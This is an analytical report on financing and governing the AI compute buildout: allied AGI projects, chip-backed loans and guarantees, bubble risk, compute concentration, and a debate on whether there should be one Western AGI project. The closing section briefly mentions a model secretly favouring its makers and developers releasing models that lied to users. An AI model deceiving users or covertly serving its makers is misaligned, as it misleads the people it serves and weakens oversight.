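Both plans depend on a clear lead over China, because a project that is far ahead has time to slow down and test its models, but that lead could alarm Beijing. Belfield thinks a joint project would frighten China less than a purely American one, since Washington would struggle to plan a surprise attack in secret if it first had to persuade allies and companies. The partners could also share edited risk assessments with China and allow inspections, as the United States and Russia did under their nuclear arms treaties.

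This is a fair argument for preferring an allied project to a national one, but it is less convincing as an argument against private development. Chinese leaders already face American companies and export controls. A partnership that bought up the best chips would extend those controls and put the strongest models under the direction of the US government. The Soviet Union answered Intelsat in 1971 with a rival network, Intersputnik, which stayed small. But satellite telephone calls never threatened the Soviet state, so its mild response is weak evidence of how China would treat a project to build AGI.

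### What governments have agreed

By June 2026, governments had agreed on parts of the looser version. Through its Pax Silica initiative, the Trump administration aims to secure key parts of the AI supply chain with partner countries, and it has said it will create an investment consortium to support the initiative. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call it a good first step, but they think its datacenter plans may focus mostly on the Gulf, and few details have emerged about how it will work. The United States and Australia also have a framework for cooperation on critical minerals.

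France and the United Arab Emirates are pursuing a joint datacenter venture without American leadership. The venture is worth more than $30 billion and has backing from Abu Dhabi's MGX. It is closer to a shared building project than Pax Silica is, but it is a commercial investment with no common programme to train models.

Allied money is also due to support the American buildout directly. Japanese funding of $33.3 billion is planned for gas plants at Ports Pike. That is more than a fifth of what the eight smaller founders would together contribute to a $1 trillion project under Forethought's plan, but it comes without a vote on what OpenAI trains there.

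## Who pays if the demand does not come?

A company that leases a building for 15 to 19 years, as Oracle has, and fills it with chips that last about five would have to replace the chips at least twice to keep it running until the lease ends. If demand is weak, it can choose not to replace them, but it still owes the rent. Financiers try to manage this risk by roughly matching the length of each debt to the life of the asset behind it, with five-year loans for chips and twenty-year bonds for buildings and power. This fails if rental income from the asset falls faster than the lender assumed, or if the customer's contract ends before the loan does.

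### How a chip loan goes wrong

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company buys $100 million of AI chips with $20 million of its own money and $80 million borrowed at 8 percent, and agrees to repay the loan in five equal annual payments. In the first year the chips earn $40 million after running costs. The lender assumed that this income would fall by 15 percent a year as newer chips came out, but it falls by 35 percent a year.

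| Year | Planned income ($ million) | Actual income ($ million) | Loan payment ($ million) | Still owed after the payment ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 66.4 |
| 2 | 34.0 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 51.6 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 16.9 | 20.0 | 35.7 |
| 4 | 24.6 | 11.0 | 20.0 | 18.6 |
| 5 | 20.9 | 7.1 | 20.0 | 0 |

From the third year, the company takes in less than it owes. Over the five years it still takes in $101 million, about $1 million more than it owes, so the lender is safe if the company has saved its early surplus. Suppose instead that the company pays the surplus to its shareholders and defaults after the second year, when it still owes the lender $52 million. A buyer who wanted an 8 percent return and expected rents to keep falling at the same rate would pay about $31 million for the chips, so the lender would lose $21 million. The shareholders would already have received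 $26 million on their $20 million investment.

A five-year contract at a fixed rent removes the risk of falling prices as long as the customer keeps paying, but a three-year contract removes it for only three years. In the example, the lender would still be owed $36 million when the three-year contract ended, and could count on only $18 million of rent at market prices.

How much this matters depends on how quickly chips earn back their cost, and estimates differ widely. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), economists at the Bank of Italy, estimate that installing a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs $4.5 million, including its share of the building and power. At cloud companies' published prices, such a rack would bring in $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year and cost about $0.2 million a year to run. They conclude that a fully rented rack pays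 for itself in about a year. If so, even a 35 percent annual fall in rents would be harmless.

However, published prices are for customers who rent by the hour. SpaceX's first deal with Anthropic, at $15 billion a year for just over 300 MW, would pay back the cost of such a campus in about ten months at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, before running costs. That fits SpaceX's statement, reported in NDTV Profit's *SpaceX Agrees To $40 Billion Chip-Financing Deal With Apollo*, that its AI investments pay back in under a year. But Anthropic was desperate for compute, and from early 2027 it can leave on 90 days' notice. OpenAI's contract with Oracle, at about $60 billion a year for 4.5 GW, takes three years to cover the cost of the campuses. A lender deciding how much to advance on five-year chips would do better to start from the Oracle price.

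Carpinelli and colleagues also point out that quick payback does not produce spare cash if the owner has to keep buying new chips. A company can make money on every generation of chips and still have little left to repay its long-term debts.

### Where the money comes from

Hyperscalers used to pay for most of the buildout from their own cash flow. Their combined free cash flow was negative in the third quarter of 2026 by Goldman Sachs' count, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*, which summarizes a CNBC report. Bonds have filled much of the gap. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice the 2025 figure and about 8 percent of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings.

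Forecasters expect more borrowing in 2027. Goldman Sachs predicts $440 billion of hyperscaler debt and another $300 billion borrowed for individual projects. Bank of America, which counts public and private AI debt together, expects $685 billion in 2027, up 31 percent, then $531 billion in 2028, about the same as in 2026.

Special-purpose vehicles supply a growing share of the rest. Chip-backed lending began in 2023, when Blackstone led a $2.3 billion private loan to the neocloud CoreWeave, according to 杨's history of the market on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *从CoreWeave到Anthropic，芯片抵押融资正重塑AI债务市场*. CoreWeave took the method from industries such as liquefied natural gas, where developers sign up customers before borrowing to build. The special-purpose vehicle, a separate company, buys the chips, the customer's payments go towards the loan, and the loan ends at about the time the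 chips wear out. CoreWeave paid an interest rate in the teens on the first loan.

The amounts have grown because chips cost two to four times as much as the datacenters that hold them. At the neocloud Nscale's main site in West Virginia, the power plant is expected to cost $6.5 billion, the datacenter and its equipment $18 billion, and the chips $47 billion. Google and Microsoft can pay for chips like these from cash or ordinary bonds, but an AI developer without a credit rating can't.

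Companies that could borrow more cheaply also use these vehicles. SpaceX wants to protect its credit rating, and Meta raised $12.55 billion for a Texas datacenter through project finance, according to El Balad's *شركات التكنولوجيا تبتكر أساليب تمويل جديدة لتمويل استثمارات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic summary of a Bloomberg report. Borrowers reportedly don't mind paying an extra percentage point or two of interest while they expect high profits from datacenters, but they will still owe it if the profits disappoint.

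### Saturn Funding Trust

The firms that arranged SpaceX's deal for Nvidia's new Rubin chips call it the largest financing so far for graphics processors, the kind of AI chip Nvidia makes. The deal works as follows:

1. Investors buy notes from Saturn Funding Trust, a legal entity that exists only for this deal. The whole package, including a bank loan, came to about $44 billion after strong demand allowed the banks to enlarge it, according to CNA's *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing*.
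2. The money waits in a separate account, in safe assets such as US Treasury bills, until the chips arrive in the first half of 2027. Világgazdaság's *A SpaceX 44 milliárd dolláros chipügylete mintát adhat az egész AI-iparnak* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, explains that this lets investors trade the notes from the first day.
3. The trust passes the money to a second entity, which buys the chips and leases them to SpaceX, according to UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026). The owner is an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo, and each lease lasts a little over five years, as Sriram reports in *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing*.
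4. SpaceX pays rent, which goes to the noteholders. Each payment covers 5 percent of the financed cost plus interest on the balance, according to the German investor site Aktiencheck's *SpaceX Anleihe* (2026). The payments are presumably quarterly, since twenty of them would repay everything in five years.

SpaceX also pays $7 billion in advance towards equipment worth $47.3 billion, according to an earlier Aktiencheck article also titled *SpaceX Anleihe*. SpaceX owes the rent even if the chips break or a force majeure event stops it from using them. Nobody guarantees what the chips will be worth if SpaceX defaults.

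SpaceX's shareholders bear the first loss if demand falls. Anthropic could leave on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX would still owe rent on any chips it could no longer rent out. It could pay from its rocket and satellite income, which few other companies that rent chips have. Noteholders lose only if SpaceX can't pay, but they would then be selling chips just after one of the largest owners of AI compute had failed. Moody's emphasises that all the notes depend on this one company.

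Investors valued the chips less as collateral than the rating agencies did. Moody's gave the senior notes A3, one step above SpaceX's own rating of Baa1, because holders have a claim on the equipment as well as the rent. But the notes pay about one percentage point more than SpaceX's ordinary bonds of similar length. Davis Hebert of the research firm CreditSights thinks the banks set the rate high on purpose to attract investors who had never bought chip-backed debt, which may explain part of the difference. On the largest class, $25.2 billion at 8.259 percent, SpaceX will in effect pay about $2.1 billion of interest in the first year.

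The accounting advantage may not last. A representative of KBRA, another rating agency, told CNBC that the notes should stay off SpaceX's balance sheet but that SpaceX will have to record the related liabilities when the leases begin.

### Hyperion

Meta's Louisiana campus uses a similar vehicle for buildings and power, which last much longer than chips. The joint venture with Blue Owl owns the site and owes bondholders $27 billion, which it will repay from Meta's rent by 2049.

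Meta can leave every four years, so the bonds would be almost unsaleable without its guarantee of a minimum value for the site. The guarantee restores most of the commitment lost through the short leases. Suppose the venture repays the debt in equal annual amounts and still owes $20 billion when Meta leaves in 2037. If the guaranteed minimum were $21 billion and the site sold for $12 billion, Meta would pay the $9 billion difference and the bondholders would be repaid in full. Without the guarantee, they would lose $8 billion.

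Meta's guarantee is capped and covers only the first 16 years of operation, according to its October 2025 announcement of the deal. With equal annual repayments, about $8 billion would still be outstanding at that point, and the bondholders would have to rely on the rent and the site for the last four years. During the first 16 years, they would bear a loss only if Meta itself were in trouble or if the site lost so much value that the shortfall exceeded the cap.

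If demand is weak, Meta's shareholders will therefore almost always pay, either through rent on a campus that Meta barely needs or through the guarantee. Every four years, Meta chooses between the two, mostly based on which costs less.

### Chipmakers that finance their own customers

Vendor financing moves some of the loss to the seller. In the late 1990s, the telephone equipment maker Lucent lent billions to new telecoms companies and had to write much of it off when they failed. AI chipmakers now mostly guarantee loans from other lenders instead of lending their own money.

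The $63 billion financing of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic shows how such a guarantee divides a loss. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment is sold, Broadcom will make up any shortfall below 72.5 percent of what is still owed on the lease. Observer's *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026) gives an example in which $100 is owed and the racks sell for $60, so Broadcom pays $12.50. Broadcom estimates that it could owe up to $43 billion once all the racks are in place.

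The 72.5 percent threshold is close to the senior lenders' share of the debt, which is roughly 71 percent. The other $18 billion or so of the $63 billion is junior debt, which is repaid last. In the $100 example, the senior lenders would get all their money back and the junior lenders would get nothing. Blackstone's funds bought $9 billion of the junior debt at a yield above 10 percent.

Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, thinks lenders underestimate the chance of finding a second customer for the chips. He compares chips to aircraft. When Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May 2026, other carriers could use its planes, and one had taken delivery of a former Spirit jet by November. The comparison works if Anthropic fails because customers prefer a competitor, since the competitor would need chips. But if demand fell across the industry, the second customer would have too little work for the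 chips too. An idle plane can also be stored for a few years until the market recovers, whereas a chip would lose most of its useful life in that time.

| | Saturn (SpaceX) | Hyperion (Meta) | Broadcom lease (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Nvidia chips and servers | Buildings and power | Broadcom chips and network equipment |
| Borrower | Saturn Funding Trust | Joint venture | Company set up for the deal |
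| Owner of the asset | Affiliate of Apollo | Blue Owl 80%, Meta 20% | Company set up for the deal |
| Who owes the rent | SpaceX | Meta | Two Anthropic subsidiaries, with the parent's guarantee |
| Length of lease | Just over five years | Four years, renewable to 2049 | Five years |
| Who guarantees the resale value | Nobody | Meta, up to a cap | Broadcom, up to 72.5% of what is owed |

Nvidia has offered larger guarantees than Broadcom in total. In August 2026 it agreed on a $500 billion framework with six large lenders, including Apollo, Blackstone and BlackRock, and promised to backstop up to a quarter of it, or $125 billion. Its Ohio guarantee has a limit of $105 billion, though the two may overlap. Chipmakers' guarantees lower the cost of borrowing. An earlier $35 billion deal for Anthropic, which Broadcom also backed, paid 5.75 percent on its largest senior class, although markets were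 calmer then than when Saturn's notes went on sale. But as in Ohio, the chipmaker would owe the most when its chip sales were lowest.

### What weak borrowers pay

CoreWeave borrows through separate vehicles for each group of customer contracts. Its 2026 loans are all secured by AI chips but involve different customers, so comparing them comes close to an experiment in what lenders care about.

In March, CoreWeave closed a loan of up to $8.5 billion backed by a contract with Meta. In May it took out a loan for two customers whose credit ratings were below investment grade. CoreWeave says its August loan runs for about five years although the customers' contracts average only three, and presents this as evidence that lenders trust the long-term value of Nvidia's chips. The latest loan also depends on Meta and is for chips in Dalton, Georgia. The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of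 US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta* reports the opening terms, and *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, another Aktiencheck article, gives the final ones.

| Loan, 2026 | Size ($ billion) | Customers | Moody's rating | Interest above the benchmark (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Up to 8.5 | Meta | A3 | 2.25 |
| May | 3.1 | Two below investment grade | Ba2 | 4.50 |
| August | 2.6 | Mixed, on contracts averaging three years | Ba2 | 5.50 |
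| December | 4.35 | Meta | Investment grade expected | About 3 |

Replacing Meta with weaker customers doubled the premium. The August loan had the same rating as the May loan but cost a full percentage point more. That difference is a rough price for the risk that customers will not renew, though markets may also have moved. Between March and December, the premium on Meta's contracts rose by 0.75 points, a small change compared with the one in CoreWeave's own bonds.

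Those bonds are not secured by chips. In early December the ones due in 2032 sold for less than 75 cents on the dollar, yielding about 16.7 percent, and the yield on the 2031 bonds came close to 18 percent on 4 December. CoreWeave's debts are more than nine times its equity, and its interest bill exceeds its operating profit. The vehicles make the bondholders' position worse, because revenue from the best contracts goes first to the chip lenders and the parent company gets what is left.

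Investors can also insure against a default with credit default swaps. In late November, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt for five years cost about $1.16 million a year, compared with roughly $300,000 for Oracle's and $139,000 for Nvidia's. If creditors recovered 40 percent of their money in a default, CoreWeave's premium would match the seller's expected losses at a default risk of about 19 percent a year. The real risk is probably lower, because the premium also includes the seller's profit for bearing it.

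The fall on 4 December followed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, around 20 percent below its internal target for the quarter. Much of CoreWeave's backlog depends on OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue is still growing fast, so this is hardly a collapse in demand, but the shortfall was enough to raise CoreWeave's cost of capital the same day.

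### How far losses could spread

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, gives the most prominent official warning so far. According to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, the report describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread to another. The ties between Nvidia, SB Energy and OpenAI at the Ohio campus are an example.

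The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), this includes debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. It is the total the companies could have to pay, not an estimate of losses, and much of it will buy chips and buildings that earn money. The total matters because investors can't easily tell which obligations would fall due together.

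People who never chose to invest in AI may also pay. The Bank of England thinks borrowing for AI may be large enough to push up interest rates worldwide, including for households and governments, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. It expects the hyperscalers, chipmakers and datacenter companies together to borrow more in 2026 than some large governments, including Britain's.

The evidence of contagion is mixed. The cost of insuring SpaceX's debt reached a record 2.66 percent a year in October, a level more typical of a junk-rated company, after worries about neoclouds spread to SpaceX even though its income is very different from theirs. Some private credit funds want to sell part of their AI and datacenter holdings. But the Bank found that the fall in technology shares, which took major indices down by 4 to 6 percent over three months, had done little damage in other markets.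 On the same day, it announced changes that would lower British banks' capital requirements, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). It probably would not have done so if it expected large losses at those banks soon.

### Is it a bubble?

Economists call a price a bubble when expected profits cannot justify it. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) splits an asset's price into a part that reflects future profits and a bubble part, which exists because buyers expect to sell at a higher price. A bubble can be rational while it lasts. Suppose investors want a 10 percent return and think there is a 20 percent chance each year that the bubble will burst and be worth nothing. The bubble part must then grow by 37.5 percent in every year it survives (1.10 / 0.80 = 1.375), so the price must keep rising further above what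 profits justify until the bubble ends.

Measuring B requires an estimate of F, which depends on guesses about rents, chip lives and competition. A critic can therefore always attribute a high price to a poor estimate of F. To address this, Wang and Chen propose judging each part of the industry separately, using five kinds of evidence that include price patterns, investor sentiment and the payback on capital expenditure. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". The signs of a bubble are strongest in privately held AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative datacenter projects. They are weakest in the leading chip and cloud companies, which already earn large profits.

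The paper sets out statistical tests but does not run them, so its conclusion rests on a review of evidence up to May 2026. The autumn's prices fit that conclusion fairly well, with CoreWeave's bonds in distress and Nvidia's debt cheap to insure against default. But the industry's layers are less separate than the paper suggests. Nvidia's sales come from spending by neoclouds and developers, and its guarantees would bring losses in the weak parts of the industry back to Nvidia.

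The opposing case is that compute remains scarce. Rich Myers of Morgan Stanley, which arranges many of these deals, told the press that a large body of evidence suggests demand for computing power is growing faster than supply. Investors wanted more of SpaceX's notes and CoreWeave's loans than the banks had to sell, and Google is renting from competitors because it can't build fast enough. Myers' argument implies that even if one developer fails, another will take its chips.

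This is good evidence about the present, so losses on loans maturing in the next year or two are unlikely. It is much weaker evidence about 2030, when the chips that SpaceX receives in 2027 will still need to earn rent and the datacenters that hyperscalers are now building will all have opened. Today's shortage is also the reason so many companies are building at once. The local bans on new datacenters could prolong the shortage, which would help lenders to sites that are already running.

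### Should taxpayers stand behind the buildout?

Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) recounts that on 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the federal government could provide a guarantee that "allows the financing to happen". A federal guarantee would let lenders charge OpenAI close to the government's interest rate. After an outcry, Friar restated the point more vaguely, saying that American industrial capacity needs both the private sector and the government to play their part. The next day Altman rejected government guarantees and said that OpenAI had discussed them only for chip factories in the United States.

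David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X on 6 November that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had at least five leading developers, so others would replace one that failed. He added that the administration did want to make permits and power generation easier to get. Such help costs taxpayers much less than a bailout would when a project fails.

Brookings, a think tank, compares Friar's idea with the transcontinental railroads. Under an 1862 act, the government gave railroad companies alternate square-mile sections of land beside the track and low-interest 30-year loans. The companies then issued private bonds against the same assets. They kept the profits, and in towns with only one line they charged farmers up to twice as much per ton for a short journey as for a longer one on a competitive route. Congress didn't create a regulator to stop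 this until 1887. Brookings concludes that any public guarantee for AI infrastructure should require the owner to serve all customers on fair and equal terms.

The condition is sensible, but the comparison with railroads is weaker than it looks. Brookings describes computing capacity as something that people can share without using it up, like data, but a chip that is training one company's model can't train another's at the same time. A rule of equal access would also need a way to decide who waits. Railroad track lasted for decades, while a government that took over a failed AI datacenter in its fourth year would own chips near the end of their lives. The railroads' double borrowing is the more useful precedent, since a public lender needs to know whether private creditors get paid before it does.

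The economic objection to guarantees is moral hazard, meaning that people take more risk when somebody else bears the loss. Suppose a $100 million datacenter has an even chance of earning $180 million or nothing. It returns $90 million on average, so nobody should build it. Without a guarantee, a lender putting up $90 million for an average return of 5 percent would need $189 million if the project succeeded, more than it could earn. With a guarantee, the lender accepts $94.5 million. The builder invests the other $10 million, keeps $85.5 million half the time, and expects to gain about $33 million, while taxpayers expect to lose about $47 million.

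A government can create the same problem without promising anything, if investors believe it would step in. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac borrowed for years at rates close to the Treasury's because investors assumed the government would rescue them, and in September 2008 it did. An implicit guarantee that strong should lower AI builders' borrowing costs too. But Oracle paid at least 7 percent to borrow in November, and the cost of insuring SpaceX's debt reached junk levels. Those prices suggest that investors expect little government help.

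SpaceX has the best claim to a government rescue. Cloonan reports in *SpaceX’s strength in space, connectivity supports initial credit ratings, firms say* that when Moody's first rated the company, it cited SpaceX's strategic relevance to the US government as the main launch provider for NASA and the Defense Department. But Washington could keep the rockets flying without repaying noteholders. US airlines have kept flying through bankruptcy while their creditors took losses, and a court could let SpaceX keep operating in the same way. The argument for rescuing an AI developer is even weaker, as long as competitors can take over its customers and chips.

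Sacks's reasoning assumes that the companies would fail one at a time. If several failed together, the pressure for a rescue would probably come from their lenders. Gray told analysts in October that some of Blackstone's insurance clients were considering selling a technology company's bonds to buy higher-yielding debt on equipment leased to the same company. When an American life insurer fails, a state guaranty association pays its policyholders up to a limit and collects the money from other insurers. Many states let those insurers deduct the cost from their taxes, so some of the loss would reach taxpayers without a vote on a bailout.

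## How does the choice of builder affect the concentration of power?

Losses from the buildout could reach people who never chose to invest in it, but far fewer people will hold the power that comes with the machines. The choice of builder affects three kinds of power differently. Companies that own the chips have one kind. AI developers that use the chips to train and run their models, often without owning any, have another. Governments have a third, because they can decide who may build by granting or refusing permits, export licences and grid connections.

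### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that the five American hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had the most, the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100s, or a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, by the same estimate.

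Few companies publish a count of their chips, so Epoch AI estimated the numbers from chipmakers' revenue and then divided Nvidia's chips among its customers. Nvidia says only that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its datacenter revenue, so Epoch AI took the split from analysts' estimates and checked it against each company's capital expenditure. It also allowed for the 5 to 10 percent discount that the largest buyers get. It counted the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as belonging to those companies. The resulting shares are accurate enough to rank the owners, but not to measure small differences between them.

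Epoch AI assigns a jointly owned datacenter to the technology company behind it. For example, it counts Colossus 2 as SpaceX's, although outside investors own part of it. This makes sense for measuring power, because Blue Owl's 80 percent stake in Hyperion gives it no say over what Meta trains there. It also means that the measured concentration doesn't change when companies sell buildings to investment funds, as more of them now do.

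The Chinese figure is the least certain. It leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled past export controls. Epoch AI estimates the smuggled chips at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Since the world total was roughly 20 million, counting them would raise China's share to between 6.5 and 13 percent, which is at most about half of Google's.

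Counting sites instead of chips is misleading. An Oxford University report, cited in GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, found that American companies ran 87 AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 (about 30 percent of the total) and European companies six. But a hub can be very small. Horinger, one of China's largest sites, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

### Who uses them

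The table compares chip ownership with the estimates of chip use in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). All figures are for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Company | Owned | Used for its own frontier AI | 90 percent range for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost none | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google (DeepMind) | About 5 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | Almost none | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
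| Meta (Superintelligence Labs) | 2.3 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The estimate for OpenAI has the best evidence, because the company disclosed that its computing capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. Epoch AI converted this power into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia sold each year, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gave nearly the same answer. The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it relies on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Anthropic spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, so either the memo's figure was too high, or Anthropic rented cheaper chips and added much of its capacity late in the year.

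OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The range depends on how long chips take to start running after the chipmaker sells them. If that takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the five developers in the table together used 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the five used 51 percent. The rest went to other companies' models, cloud customers, and the systems that choose ads and posts on social media.

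Google owned about three times as much compute as its AI laboratory used, while OpenAI probably used more than any other developer and owned almost none. Whether use or ownership is the better measure of power depends on the contracts. During a long lease, the tenant decides what to train, and most of Anthropic's contracts run to 2033 or later. When a lease ends, the owner can refuse to renew it. Use is therefore the better measure for the next few years, and ownership for the 2030s. Cloud products are an exception, because a developer whose models run inside Amazon's or Microsoft's services may be unable to move those chips to research even today.

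Use of compute could soon become much more concentrated. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the two companies held 20 percent of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the world total tripled, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that the growth could last, since annual spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double each year to sustain it. Still, a buildout led by five hyperscalers could end with two companies using most of the compute.

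### What competition authorities have found

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, examines three partnerships. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. What the cloud companies got in return varied by deal and included shares in the developer, part of its revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to be its exclusive or preferred supplier. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud, which made it harder for them to switch to another provider.

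The investors could also see information that other companies could not, including a developer's finances, its customers' usage and its chip plans. The FTC staff noted that a cloud company might use this information to build competing models. They made no finding that anyone had broken the law, and most of their evidence dates from before October 2024. OpenAI depended on Microsoft only until it needed more compute than Microsoft would build, but the information problem has lasted longer. A landlord that doesn't train models, such as Macquarie or GIC, has much less use for what it learns about its tenant, which is an advantage of dividing the work among firms that don't compete.

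European regulators have looked mainly at ordinary cloud customers. In June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft of its preliminary view that their clouds should be designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on large platforms, even though neither cloud meets the act's numerical thresholds. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites high switching costs and describes AI tools and partnerships as a decisive factor when businesses choose a cloud. According to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, the two companies have 55 percent of the European market, and the final decision may come within weeks.

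Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the cloud market and concluded that competition was "not working well", as DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation* reported. By October 2026 Amazon and Microsoft had stopped charging departing customers to move their data and had begun connecting their datacenters to rivals'. The CMA wants them to do more and may still open a formal investigation, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*.

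These remedies would help a bank that wants to move its software from one cloud to another. They would do little for Anthropic, which owes Amazon at least $110 billion regardless of the cost of switching, and nothing for a small developer that can't get chips from anyone. Competition law can improve the terms on which owners rent out compute, but it has much less effect on how much they build or which developer they build it for.

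### Governments and the power to refuse

More than 70 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). The US government can regulate those machines no matter which company owns them, and its export licences cover many of the machines abroad. Voters also have some of this power. In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress after many of their candidates campaigned against datacenters.

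Other governments are trying to reduce their dependence by building their own AI infrastructure. State-backed AI projects outside the United States and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025, according to a think-tank count that GZERO Media cites. But the amounts of computing power are small. Europe's seven gigafactories would have about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at full size, equal to 7.5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. If that total triples in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, the same capacity will equal 2.5 percent of it before any of the sites has a builder.

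When a government regulates private owners, they keep some check on its power because they can sue, lobby or build elsewhere. A government that builds and runs the machines itself has all three kinds of power. The debate about a single national project is mainly about whether the benefits justify that concentration.

### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, compares how a single project and several competing ones would affect racing, security and power. In a single project, as they define it, only one organisation in the West would do pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

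Merging the projects would remove the pressure on Western developers to cut corners to beat one another. Davidson and Hadshar think regulation could remove some of this pressure without a merger, and that competition also has good effects, such as developers checking one another's systems. The effect on China is harder to predict. A larger American lead would leave more time to slow down later, so speeding up now could reduce racing. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan, and it would be politically hard to stop an American project created to beat China.

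Epoch AI's figures give some idea of how much time a merger could save. The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. OpenAI's compute has been quadrupling every year, and at that pace it would reach the same total by itself in about 11 months. Pooling the chips would provide this gain only once, and bureaucracy could easily cancel it out.

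A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security, but thieves would also try harder to steal its models. Davidson and Hadshar think a single project would do more to keep models away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying.

Davidson and Hadshar argue against merging AI projects into one because it would concentrate power. With no competitor, the project would have little reason to sell its best models, so everybody else would have weaker tools. Fewer outside experts would be able to discover that a model secretly favoured its makers. The project would also work more closely with the White House than several companies could, which would make it easier for a small group to seize control of the government. Rules could limit all this in principle, but Davidson and Hadshar ask what would make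 such a powerful project obey them. They conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" and that anyone very confident of the opposite is mistaken. They also think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects. Belfield ranks an allied project more favourably, but that ranking depends on partners that can restrain Washington.

The best reply came from a critic in the online discussion of the note, who compared each project to a draw from an urn that contains both safe and dangerous AIs. If a single dangerous AI could cause a catastrophe that the safe ones couldn't prevent, the world should draw as few times as possible. If each draw independently carries a 5 percent risk, the chance of disaster rises to 14 percent with three projects and 23 percent with five. Davidson and Hadshar answered that more projects also mean more attempts to make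 AI safe. One responsible developer could change how all the others behave by publishing a method that works or strong evidence of danger. Hadshar was also more worried about a dangerous AI with no equals than about one among several safe AIs.

The disagreement is about whether attack is easier than defence. If it is, a good model can't make up for a bad one, and the urn argument holds. Davidson thought that the good example would matter more over the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design civilisation-ending weapons.

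The same critic made a similar point about theft. If a thief has a 50 percent chance of stealing from one project, but only a 33 percent chance with each of three because effort is divided, the chance of at least one success is still 70 percent. Three projects would be safer than one only if the thief's chance with each fell below about 21 percent. This calculation assumes that the three defences fail independently. If the same method worked against all of them or none, the chance of at least one success would be 33 percent.

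Another commenter thought centralising would slow AI progress a great deal, citing nuclear fusion research, which they said moved quickly in the 1960s, when there were many projects, and slowed drastically once the field had centralised. Someone else thought fusion was held back mainly by the materials and electronics of the time. In a later exchange, after developers had released models that lied to users and customers had kept using them, Davidson was more worried about racing than before. Davidson wrote that two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

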